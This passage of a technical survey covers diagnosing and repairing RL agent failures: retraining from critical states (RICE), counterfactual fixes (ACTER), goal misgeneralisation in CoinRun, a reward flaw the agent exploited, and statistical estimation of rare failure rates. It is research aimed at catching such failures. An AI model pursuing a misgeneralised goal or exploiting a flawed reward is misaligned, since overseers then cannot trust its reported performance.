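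They compared RICE with four alternatives. The first continued ordinary training. The second, Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning (JSRL), begins each episode with the old policy and switches to a learning policy at points set by a schedule rather than an explanation. The third restarted only from critical states, as StateMask had done, without the exploration bonus. The fourth was RICE without the mask, with restart states picked at random from the agent's runs. The table gives average reward, except for malware, where it gives the percentage that escaped detection.

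| Task | Before | More training | JSRL | Critical states only | RICE, random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,635 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,964 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.23 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,128 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Selfish mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.88 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
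| Cyber defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −22.97 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.26 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware | 42.2% | 49.3% | 43.1% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |

RICE did best on every task, but on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah it beat plain further training by less than 1%. Those agents had little left to gain from a better choice of starting points. Its lead was larger in the applications. On driving, RICE scored 27% more than further training, although the scores varied considerably (standard deviations of 1.65 and 3.10). On malware, it led by about 8 percentage points, which was no larger than the standard deviation of either result.

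The comparison with random states is the best test of the explanation, because nothing else differs. On driving and cyber defence, restarting from random states did worse than continuing to train, while restarting from the states identified with the mask did much better. The improvement on these tasks therefore can't come only from varied starts or the exploration bonus. RICE did nearly as well with the original StateMask scores as with the simplified mask.

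### Why restarting only from critical states overfits

On driving and cyber defence, restarting only from critical states left the agent worse than before any retraining. Cheng and colleagues looked into the problem on a separate malware agent, which could choose among 16 ways of altering a file:

| Retraining | Tested from | Escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary starts | 33.8% |
| More training | Ordinary starts | 38.8% |
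| Critical states only | Critical states | 50.8% |
| Critical states only | Ordinary starts | 36.2% |
| Mixed starts | Ordinary starts | 58.4% |
| Mixed starts and exploration bonus | Ordinary starts | 68.2% |

The agent that practised only from critical states did well from those states but lost most of its advantage on the real task, which begins with an unaltered file. Before retraining, it almost always added bytes to unused space in the file, but afterwards it almost always changed the timestamp, even from ordinary starting states. This suggests that it lost its advantage because it had learned an action that helped partway through an episode and stopped using the one it had relied on at the beginning. Developers risk the same kind of forgetting when they retrain an agent only on counterexamples.

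With mixed starts, the agent used both actions often. Across the tasks, β = 0.25 or 0.5 generally worked best, and both extremes did poorly. A developer who tested the retrained agent only where it used to fail would have seen the 50.8% but not the 36.2%.

### What the guarantee assumes

Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for RICE. It puts an upper limit on how far the retrained policy can fall short of the best possible one from ordinary starts:

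shortfall ≤ ε / (β (1 − γ)²) · max [ d*(s) / d(s) ]

Here d*(s) is how often the best policy visits state s, d(s) is how often RICE's selection of critical states produces it, and ε is how much the retrained policy could still gain by changing single actions. The maximum is over all states. If the selection rarely produces a state that the best policy often visits, the ratio is large and the limit is weak.

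The claim that the mask gives a tighter limit than random states rests on several assumptions:

- In every state, random actions are no better on average than the agent's own.
- The original agent already visits all the states that the best policy would visit.
- Policies that earn more reward also cover the best policy's states at least as well, as measured by the ratio above. The researchers illustrate this with an environment of only two states.
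- Choosing states by mask score is equivalent to taking them from a better policy's episodes. The proof needs the score to depend on the action as well as the state. The mask receives only the state, but the researchers argue that it takes the action into account indirectly.

A tighter upper limit doesn't guarantee a better policy, and the formula doesn't explain why mixed starts help. For a given ε, the limit is lowest when β = 1, meaning all training starts from critical states, but that choice did poorly in the experiments.

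The assumption about random actions also fails where the agent makes its worst mistakes. Suppose pushing right near the edge of the track is worth 10 and pushing left is worth 120, but the agent always pushes right. A random push is worth 65 on average, so RICE's mask would gain both reward and its bonus by replacing the agent's action. RICE would therefore score this state as unimportant. StateMask's original objective is less prone to this error because it penalises any change in average total reward, including an increase.

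RICE's scores are therefore better at finding steps where the agent's skill matters than steps where it blunders. A step can be both, as in one driving example where the mask highlighted the moment when the car cut across two lanes into the path of another car. After retraining, the agent took a different route and avoided the collision. This single example does not show how often the mask finds such mistakes.

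### Finding actions that would have avoided the failure

A mask score shows when an action mattered but not what the agent should have done. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for a counterfactual sequence, a changed version of the last few actions that avoids the failure. It accepts any yes-or-no definition of failure, such as a collision, so it doesn't depend on the reward. It looks back five steps in a driving task and ten in a tomato-growing task.

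A new sequence must avoid the failure when everything outside the agent's control happens exactly as before, such as the other cars making the same moves. Among the sequences that pass, ACTER prefers those that:

- stay close to the original actions
- change few actions
- change recent actions rather than earlier ones
- still work when chance events differ

To measure the last of these, it reruns the sequence with different traffic or weather and calculates how often the fix prevents the failure. A fix that prevents the crash in 17 of 20 reruns scores 85%. The reruns help identify fixes that are unlikely to work again, such as a lane change that worked only because another driver happened to brake.

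These preferences can conflict, so ACTER uses a genetic algorithm that keeps each action sequence unless another is at least as good on every preference and better on at least one. Suppose that braking one step earlier prevents a crash in 60% of reruns, while braking and then changing lanes prevents it in 90% but changes two actions. ACTER keeps both, so users can choose between the simpler fix and the more reliable one. It drops a third fix that changes the same two steps as much as the second does but works in only 50% of reruns.

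Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 crashes and compared it with methods that pick out one important step and try random alternatives there. Success in new traffic is an average over the fixes that each method found:

| Step the method changes | Crashes with a fix | Success in new traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between best and worst Q-values | 23% | 66% |
| Agent most certain | 15% | 62% |
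| Agent least certain | 53% | 75% |
| Low point in reward | 20% | 61% |
| High point in estimated value | 44% | 76% |
| Chosen by ACTER's search | 89% | 85% |

ACTER had an advantage because it could change several actions, and it changed about 1.5 of the five on average. It also offered 2.4 different fixes per crash, against 1.2 to 1.7 for the other methods. The result in the first row is relevant to critical states in general, because a large gap in Q-values is much the same sign of importance as the variance that Karino and colleagues use. Changing the action where the gap was large prevented fewer than a quarter of the crashes. The agent's uncertainty was a better guide to which action to change.

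The pattern reversed on the tomato task. Changing an action the agent was certain about saved the plant in 90% of 62 failures, while changing one it was uncertain about never did. Many of the plants died because the agent failed to harvest them in time, and Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that the agent was falsely confident. No single measure of importance worked well on both tasks.

ACTER found a fix for every dead plant, but the reported success in different weather is zero for ACTER and for every other method that found a fix. The researchers nevertheless describe ACTER as the most robust method on both tasks. Harvesting earlier should work in most weather, so the zeros may reflect an error in measurement or reporting. Either way, the tomato task provides no evidence that the fixes still work when the weather changes.

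The user study was also disappointing. Sixty people, who needed no particular expertise, saw ten crashes with explanations. One group saw ACTER's alternative actions, and the other saw only which action to change. Both groups then diagnosed nine new crashes without help. The ACTER group correctly identified the action to change in 42.6% of cases and the right correction in 17.0%, compared with 42.2% and 18.5% for the other group. Yet the ACTER group reported more confidence in their understanding and rated the explanations as more useful. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying.

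The study tested whether people could learn general lessons from ten examples. It did not test the more likely use, in which a developer runs ACTER on a particular crash and gets the correction for it directly. Other counterfactual explanations have had better results. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) reports that a related tool, RACCER, helped users understand agents better than a rival method did, though it had trouble when the agent had many actions to choose from.

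ACTER does not retrain the agent, but its output could be used for retraining. A developer could restart the episode just before the first changed action and reward the agent for avoiding the crash. Unlike mask scores, ACTER's output shows that at least one sequence of actions from that point avoids it.

### Simulators that can return to any state

RICE has to restore a simulator to the middle of an episode, and ACTER also has to replay the same chance events. Neither is usually possible with a real robot or in real traffic. Cheng and colleagues reply that developers already train most such agents in simulators, particularly for driving. Where exact restoration is impossible, they suggest training the agent to reach the critical state through a series of intermediate goals, though the agent would have to learn this before retraining could begin.

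RICE also needs a reasonably good starting agent. In a version of Mountain Car, the original agent rarely left the area around its starting point, so its episodes contained no useful states to restart from, and RICE did no better than the exploration bonus alone. Even with a good agent, some restarts are wasted, because a state can be critical even when the agent already handles it perfectly. Cheng and colleagues suggest filtering out such states by checking whether the agent's value estimates there still have large errors.

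### Importance for reward and importance for safety

EDGE, StateMask and RICE all measure importance by total reward, which can rank dangerous mistakes too low. In Cart-Pole, an unsafe crossing of the edge late in an episode reduces total reward far less than an early fall of the pole, so training on reward pushes a mask much more strongly to preserve the actions that keep the pole up.

The problem is worse when the reward favours unsafe behaviour. If a car gets more reward by ignoring stop signs, random braking at a sign would lower its reward, so the mask might correctly mark the sign as a decisive moment. Retraining from that moment with the same reward would make the car better at ignoring the sign. The driving scores for RICE have a similar limitation. That task penalises collisions but also rewards progress and speed, so a rise from 10.30 to 17.03 does not show how many collisions remain.

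One remedy is to measure importance against a stated safety condition. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) does this for a range of conditions, but its method requires the environment's transition probabilities. A developer could also train StateMask with a penalty for each failure instead of the usual reward. The important steps would then be those where random actions change the failure rate, though the mask would have little to learn from if failures were rare.

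Mask scores can also reveal that the reward is wrong. In the malware task, Cheng and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes compressed the same file several times in a row and earned a similar reward each time, while the mask scored only the first compression as important. They found that the reward was based on comparing each new version with the original file rather than with the previous version, so the agent kept earning rewards for a change it had already made. Most of the intermediate rewards were also close to zero. They corrected the comparison, tripled the intermediate rewards and trained a new agent. It escaped detection 72.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% under the old reward and 57.5% after retraining the old agent from its critical states with RICE.

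## Tracing a failure to its cause in training

Cheng and colleagues improved their malware agent more by correcting its reward than by retraining it from critical states. An explanation that only locates failures can leave such a cause hidden. Suppose a driving agent keeps hitting slower cars. A failure rule, a surrogate and a search for critical states might all agree that it fails when it approaches a slower car at high speed. That could be true for any of these reasons:

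- The reward for speed outweighs the penalty for a collision.
- Slow cars were rare in training.
- The agent receives single camera images, which do not show how fast the other car is moving.
- A programming error kept the network from learning properly.

More practice behind slow cars would help if they were rare in training, but it would not fix a fault in the reward, the camera input or the code.

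A developer could retrain the agent on its failures and see whether they stop. This is reasonable for Cart-Pole, where training is quick, but less so for an agent that takes weeks to train. If the failures stop only in the situations the developer tests, their cause might remain.

### BXRL and the measurement of behaviour

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should explain the recurring behaviour that leads to failures instead of each failure separately. It mentions warehouse robots that drove towards each other at high speed and swerved at the last moment. Three of them once collided and caused a large fire, and the same behaviour could cause many more collisions.

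Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning (BXRL) defines a behaviour measure as any function m that takes a policy π and returns a number. A higher m(π) means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, the measure could be the agent's average probability of not slowing down across a fixed set of observations in which it is close behind another car.

Because the observations are fixed, a developer can calculate m without running a simulation. The developer can also calculate the gradient of m, which shows how a small change to each of the network's weights would strengthen or weaken the behaviour.

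In the main example, an agent drives on a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles ahead. Its reward at each step is

r = −1 · (collision) + 0.4 · (speed) + 0.1 · (lane)

Speed counts as 0 at 20 metres per second or less and 1 at 30 or more. Lane runs from 0 for the leftmost lane to 1 for the rightmost. To measure dangerous driving, Rachum and colleagues picked six observations in which the agent steered left, steered right or accelerated and crashed two steps later. There were two observations for each action. The measure is

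m = ⅓ · [ average P(left) + average P(right) + average P(faster) ]

where each average covers the two observations for that action. If the averages were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, m would be 0.6.

The researchers followed the agent through training. In the first million steps, it learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. The rate reached 0.85 by four million steps. The agent then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed what it lost by crashing. Three steps at full speed earn 1.2 points more than three slow ones, which exceeds the 1-point penalty for a collision, leaving aside any reward lost after the crash.

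This explanation points to the reward, but it came from comparing the parts of the reward during training, not from gradients. Rachum and colleagues built the simulator, defined the measure and tracked it through training, but they did not implement any method for explaining why it rose or fell.

They propose adapting three existing methods, of which one traces behaviour back to training data. It would score each training record, meaning one step of the agent's experience, by

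influence = ∇m · g

Here ∇m is the direction of weight change that strengthens the behaviour, and g is the direction in which the record pushed the weights. Suppose a network has only two weights, ∇m is (2, −1) and a record's g is (0.3, 0.1). The record's influence is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it strengthened the behaviour. A record whose g is (−0.2, 0.2) has an influence of −0.6, so it weakened the behaviour.

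If the highest-scoring records in the highway example were steps where the car accelerated and earned more reward, the reward would be a likely cause. If they came from a few unusual traffic situations, the developer might instead change the mix of situations in training.

The other two proposals would estimate how much each input, such as the distance to the car ahead, contributes to the behaviour, and find the smallest change to the policy that would reduce that behaviour. That change might be to slow down more often when another car is close ahead.

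The influence score covers only the current round of training, so it leaves out any effect a record may have on later learning by leading the agent to new situations. The formula also assumes simpler weight updates than most training programs use.

Choosing the observations is difficult too. A measure of overtaking based on cars 20 metres ahead could miss a policy that overtakes at 10 metres. Because the collision measure uses only the six chosen observations, a developer could lower it by changing what the agent does in those six while the agent still crashes in other situations.

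### Faults in the training program

Before examining what an agent learned, a developer needs to know whether the program trained it correctly. Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, examined 761 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues and found 27 faults specific to deep reinforcement learning, which they sorted into 11 types. They then asked 19 developers and researchers which types they had met:

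| Part of the program | Fault | Had met it |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the environment | Not advancing the environment to its next state | 37% |
| | Missing the end of an episode | 58% |
| | Not resetting or closing the environment | 63% |
| Exploration | No exploration | 89% |
| | Poorly chosen exploration rate | 89% |
| Network updates | Wrong update rule | 89% |
| | Updating too often or too rarely | 84% |
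| | Updating the wrong network, or none | 84% |
| | Wrong gradients | 68% |
| Output layer | Wrong kind of output | 47% |
| | Wrong final function applied to the output | 58% |

One developer's Cart-Pole agent was stuck at a low reward because the program always chose the action with the highest Q-value, so the agent could not discover that another action was better. The accepted answer added random actions with probability 2^(−n/30), where n is the episode number. This makes every action random at the start, about half at episode 30 and about an eighth at episode 90. In the survey, 63% of participants had encountered missing exploration and rated it both serious and hard to fix, the highest share for any type.

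A developer who looked only at this agent's failing episodes might conclude that it needed more practice near the edge of the track. That practice would not fix the lack of exploration, which could cause problems elsewhere.

The taxonomy does not cover badly designed rewards. Three participants raised problems with defining the task or its reward, but Nikanjam and colleagues did not count these as program faults. They also found only 27 faults, and just 9% of the people they invited answered the survey.

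The researchers also built DRLinter, which checks the structure of a program without running it. On 21 faulty programs it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. It works only for deep Q-learning.

### Reading symptoms from training traces

Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, present a tool that watches the program during training. RLExplorer records rewards, actions and network weights, and warns the developer when they depart from what healthy training usually looks like. Its checks include the following:

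- The randomness of the agent's actions should start high and fall gradually. A sharp drop may mean that the agent has stopped exploring, and large swings may mean that the learning rate is too high.
- Episode rewards should vary less as training proceeds. If they don't, the exploration rate may be wrong.
- The network's outputs should change only slightly from one update to the next.
- Deep Q-learning programs keep a second copy of the network to stabilise learning. The copy should match the main network after each scheduled update.

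The researchers tested the tool on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow with 12 known faults. It diagnosed 10 of the faults (83%), including the missing exploration in the Cart-Pole program above. It missed a wrongly calculated discounted reward, although it did warn that the agent's uncertainty was not falling and that its reward was still far from the maximum. It also failed to detect that a function was missing between network layers, which it does not check for. The tool increased running time by about 16% on average.

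Nine of the 11 programs trained Cart-Pole agents, so the result may not hold for larger tasks. All 11 were faulty, so the test also did not measure how often RLExplorer warns about correct programs. Bouchoucha and colleagues examined the extra warnings by hand and judged most relevant to the known fault.

They also gave 15 practitioners a Cart-Pole program with five added faults. Participants had 15 minutes to find the faults by hand, then another 10 minutes with RLExplorer. On average, they diagnosed 0.87 faults by hand and a further 3.13 with RLExplorer, about 3.6 times as many. Six participants found no faults by hand, but everyone found at least one with RLExplorer.

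This comparison is not clear-cut, because everyone used the tool second and on the same program. By then they had studied the code for 15 minutes, which favours the tool, but they may also have found the easiest faults by hand, which counts against it. The researchers had also marked where the faults were, so participants only had to work out what was wrong there. A fairer test would use two programs and have half the participants start with the tool.

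RLExplorer mainly detects problems that prevent an agent from learning well, so it may detect nothing wrong with an agent that trains smoothly and earns high reward but fails dangerously in rare situations.

### CoinRun and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson when the program and the reward are both correct. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end. Obstacles kill the character on contact, and only the coin gives a reward.

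In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the right end, but it usually ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

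In every training level, running right and seeking the coin had the same result, so the reward did not favor either behavior. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, however varied their obstacles. The problem would not have appeared in the training log either, because the log contained no levels with the coin elsewhere.

Even after someone moves the coin, the success rate alone can misleadingly suggest that an agent seeks the coin but often fails to reach it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a simple program that ignored the coin, moving right and jumping at random, collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from avoiding obstacles.

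Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was running to the right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

The agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, was also tested on 950 images. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level, but the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. With the passable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, yet the agent kept going. The critic therefore assigned high value to being at the wall, while the policy was to move right. An explanation of the agent's goal based on the critic's estimates would have been wrong.

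The agent had learned to run right, which suggests adding training levels in which running right does not lead to the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. An agent that ignored the coin would still collect it by accident in about half of those levels, so a difference of about 1% in total reward was enough to change what the agents learned.

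Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins spread across the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. In that task, however, widening the area where the cheese could appear helped only once the area was quite large.

These experiments compare agents trained from scratch on different sets of levels, so they do not show how much further training an existing agent would need to stop running right. The researchers also knew which feature to vary because they had designed the problem. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it was following colour rather than shape. A developer probably would not have known this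 without running the test.

### Reading the network's features in failing episodes

An agent can also fail because it does not see something or misinterprets what it sees. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a CoinRun agent that failed in about 1 in 200 ordinary levels. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network's internal activity raised or lowered its output. They grouped this activity into features, many of which responded to recognisable objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

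Researchers went through several of a video game agent's failures step by step. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent drifted into it. In another, the platform the agent was going to land on moved out of view, and the agent fell short. The network received only the current image and had no memory, so it could not account for an object that had just disappeared. Giving the agent a memory would address this more directly than more practice with buzzsaws. Some failures also involved bad luck, because the agent chose its actions partly at random.

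The features also revealed mistakes in perception. The network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. In another case, it classified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Both errors lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's actions.

To test their reading of the features, the researchers changed the network's weights to suppress one feature at a time. If a feature really detects buzzsaws, suppressing it should cause more deaths from buzzsaws but few others. They ran each version on 10,000 levels:

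| Version | Killed by buzzsaw | Killed by enemy moving left | Killed by enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature suppressed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature suppressed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The results support the interpretation, since each change mainly increased the expected kind of death. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the smaller rise in the last column. But buzzsaws killed the agent far more often when they were invisible than when the feature for detecting them was suppressed, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

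Hilton and colleagues hand-picked the failures they describe, and their method depends on training with varied levels. Two researchers rated 4% to 53% of the features as understandable in agents trained on 100 levels, compared with 70% to 96% in agents trained on 100,000. The hardest agents to interpret could therefore be those trained with too little variety, which may also be the most likely to need a diagnosis.

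A feature also shows what the network detects but not what the agent is trying to reach. An agent can recognise coins and still run past them, so a developer has to move the coin to test whether the agent is pursuing it.

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) offer a way to distinguish an agent's failures to notice something from its bad decisions. They blurred small parts of the screen in video games to see which parts affected the agent's output, and compared these with a model's predictions of where expert players would look. For each game, they examined 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life.

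In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's attention resembled the experts' less in these frames than in ordinary play, which suggests that it was overlooking important objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, its attention resembled theirs more in these frames, so the agent probably noticed the ghosts but chose the wrong move. The researchers warn that such attention maps only suggest explanations, which a developer should test by changing the situation.

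### Choosing the remedy

A developer can combine these tests to decide what to repair:

| Likely cause | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Training traces look abnormal, or a value calculated by hand differs from the program's | Correct the code and train again |
| Wrong reward | Over many episodes, the unsafe policy earns at least as much as a safe one | Change the reward, then retrain |
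| Missing information | Situations that need different actions look the same to the agent, or the failure stops when it receives the missing information | Add memory, a sensor or another input |
| Missing situations | A safe policy would earn more and the agent has the information it needs, but training rarely included such cases | Add situations in which the learned habit and the intended behaviour have different results |

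Checking for bugs first makes sense because they can look like the other causes. For example, an agent that never explores because of a bug will also have missed many situations, but adding new starting states would not fix its exploration.

The next step is to check the reward, since retraining under a wrong reward can strengthen the failure. In CoinRun, the agent earns nothing for running past the coin, so the reward is not the cause. The reward is probably at fault in the highway example, where the agent's total reward rose even as it crashed more often. Reward and failures have to be compared over many episodes, because a single crash may earn little even when reckless driving increases the average reward.

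To check for missing information, a developer could replay the CoinRun failure with the enemy moved so that the buzzsaw stays visible. If the agent then avoids the buzzsaw, it needs memory. If it still hits the buzzsaw, the developer can check how often training included similar jumps. If there were many, the agent may need more practice, and restarting from critical states is a reasonable next step.

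A failure may have more than one cause. Take the cart that leaves its track at step 190 with the pole upright. If the code is correct, a developer would check the reward next. Staying on the track for all 200 steps would earn only 10 more points, so the reward discourages the failure only slightly. The agent observes its position and velocity, so it probably has the information it needs. The developer could add a large penalty for crossing the edge and retrain. If the cart still left the track, the developer would next start some episodes near the edge, with the cart moving outwards but slowly enough to stop in time.

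## Does a record of failures show that an agent is safe enough to deploy?

After tracing a failure to its cause and repairing it, a developer still has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to use. Researchers disagree about what evidence should settle this. Some want to find as many different failures as possible, while others want to estimate how often the agent will fail in use. Safety engineers want an argument that starts from the harm the agent could do and shows how each source of harm is controlled.

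### Why search results are not a failure rate

On Cart-Pole, 2,367 of the 5,441 episodes in STARLA's budget failed, about 44%. This percentage depends on the search as much as on the agent. A search that keeps making small changes to a known failure can fill its whole budget with failures from one situation that users would rarely encounter. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore separates falsification, the search for individual failures, from estimating the probability of failure, and notes that falsification usually covers only a small part of the possible failures.

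A search that finds no failures can be just as misleading. Lin and colleagues tested a Mountain Car agent that failed in 56 of 100,000 random tests. In 19 of 20 attempts, the rival tool G-Model, which trains a generative model to produce test configurations, ran 100,000 tests on the same agent without finding a failure. G-Model tends to test configurations at the edges of the range, but the failures were further in.

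### The bound from clean tests

Random tests do measure a rate, even when none of them fails. Suppose the agent fails in a share p of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent fails in 0.1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent runs is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely. So after 3,000 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the limit after n clean runs is about 3/n, because the chance of n clean runs at failure rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

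Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that can tolerate at most one at-fault accident in 100 million miles. By the same formula, its cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without one. Shorter tests often miss failures. A tester who runs 1/p tests has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. With 2/p tests, the chance is 14% by Uesato and colleagues' own formula, although they put it above 50%.

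The bound holds only for the version of the agent that the tester ran. If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%. After repairing that failure, the developer can't count the other 2,999 runs toward a new bound, because the repaired agent is a different policy and may fail elsewhere.

For the limit to hold, situations must also occur as often in testing as they will in use. Applied to G-Model's 100,000 tests without a failure, the formula would give a limit of 0.003%, about a nineteenth of the failure rate that random testing found. Even a correct limit applies only to the average failure rate across all situations. If a drone fails only in strong wind, on 5% of those flights, and 1% of all flights meet strong wind, its overall failure rate is 0.05%. A customer on a windy coast might see a rate close to 5%.

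### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

To find failures with less effort than random testing takes, Uesato and colleagues train a model on the agent's training log to predict which configurations will lead to failure, as Biagiola and Tonella later did for INDAGO. The failures in the log come from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. Uesato and colleagues use only the last 200,000 episodes of training for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for a simulated racing car. The model's inputs are the configuration, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration.

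To see why this can work, suppose for simplicity that the chance of failure is the configuration's difficulty multiplied by the agent's weakness. An early version that fails 100 times as often as the finished agent then gives the model 100 times as many examples of difficult configurations. The model's estimate of the finished agent's weakness may be wrong, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the configurations are still ranked in the same order.

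To find a failure, the researchers draw random configurations (10,000 for the humanoid, 1,000 for the car) and run the agent only in the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeat this until the agent fails.

To estimate the failure rate, they have to correct for testing difficult configurations too often. Importance sampling makes this correction by giving each test a weight:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ, where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

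Here cᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it passes, p(x) is how often configuration x normally occurs, and q(x) is how often the tester selects it. Suppose 1% of configurations are hard, the agent fails in 5% of those, and it never fails in the rest. The true failure rate is then 0.05%. A tester runs 1,000 episodes, half of them on hard configurations, and sees about 25 failures. The raw failure rate is 2.5%, but each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000, which is 0.05%. If the tester had sampled the 1,000 episodes at their normal frequencies, they would probably have seen no failures.

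The estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) multiplied by the square root of the failure probability. If one configuration is 100 times as likely to fail as another, the tester should therefore oversample it by a factor of 10 relative to the other. Predicting the failure probabilities poorly makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the tester has some chance of drawing every configuration that can fail.

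The table gives the number of episodes needed to find a failure, as a median over five agents, and to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time.

| Goal | Driving, random | Driving, predictor | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | 1,000 | 3 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

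The predictor saves far more testing when the goal is to find one failure than when it is to estimate how often the agent fails. Any failure will do for the first goal, but an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in proportion. The researchers also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, and the one they picked was over three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. Reliability had not improved steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

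### When the predictor overlooks a kind of failure

Suppose that in the example above another 1% of configurations also fail 5% of the time, but the predictor rates them as easy. The true failure rate is now 0.1%. Only about five of the 1,000 tests come from this overlooked group, so there is a 78% chance that none of them fails and the estimate stays near 0.05%. If one does fail, its weight of nearly 2 raises the estimate to about 0.25%. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but a tester who runs it once will usually get about half the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

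Uesato and colleagues give reasons why under-coverage may be less severe in their method. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, and their humanoid model also raises its estimate for unfamiliar configurations. They suggest running random tests alongside and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. On their two tasks, they could check the results against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. A tester who uses importance sampling because random testing would take too many episodes won't have that check.

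The method also assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the finished one. Xu and colleagues later found stale labels, which show that individual outcomes often change, but the predictor has to capture only the general pattern. One of the five humanoid agents did not fail when rerun on all the configurations that had caused failures in training, but it still failed on others.

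### Later methods for estimating rare failures

Uesato and colleagues rejected two standard methods for rare events because a pass or fail result doesn't show how close a run came to failing. One of them, subset simulation, divides a rare event into stages. For Cart-Pole, it could estimate the chance that the cart passes 1.8 units, then the chance that it goes on to 2.0, and so on to the edge. Five stages with a 10% chance each give an overall chance of 1 in 100,000, and each stage is common enough to measure. *SCARCE* (2026) uses subset simulation where there is no natural measure of distance to failure, by learning from data how close a case is to the failures.

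The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts the tests towards the failures found so far. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses it on language models that rarely make mistakes, after finding that the mistakes cluster in certain kinds of question. It still draws some tests from the original distribution, which limits the importance weights. If a tenth of the tests come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

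*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a method similar to testing weaker agents. It counteracts a language model's safety training to make failures more frequent, measures how often they occur, and extrapolates back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 using up to roughly 1,000 labelled runs, plus a scan of unlabelled runs that took little compute.

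*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) varies the starting conditions of a robot's episode and also the terrain or the forces on the robot during the episode. The episode's weight is then the product of the ratios from every step. If the ratio were 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight would be nearly 14,000, and a single failure could dominate the estimate. Importance sampling therefore becomes less reliable the more a tester intervenes during the episode.

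### Failures in blocks and at isolated points

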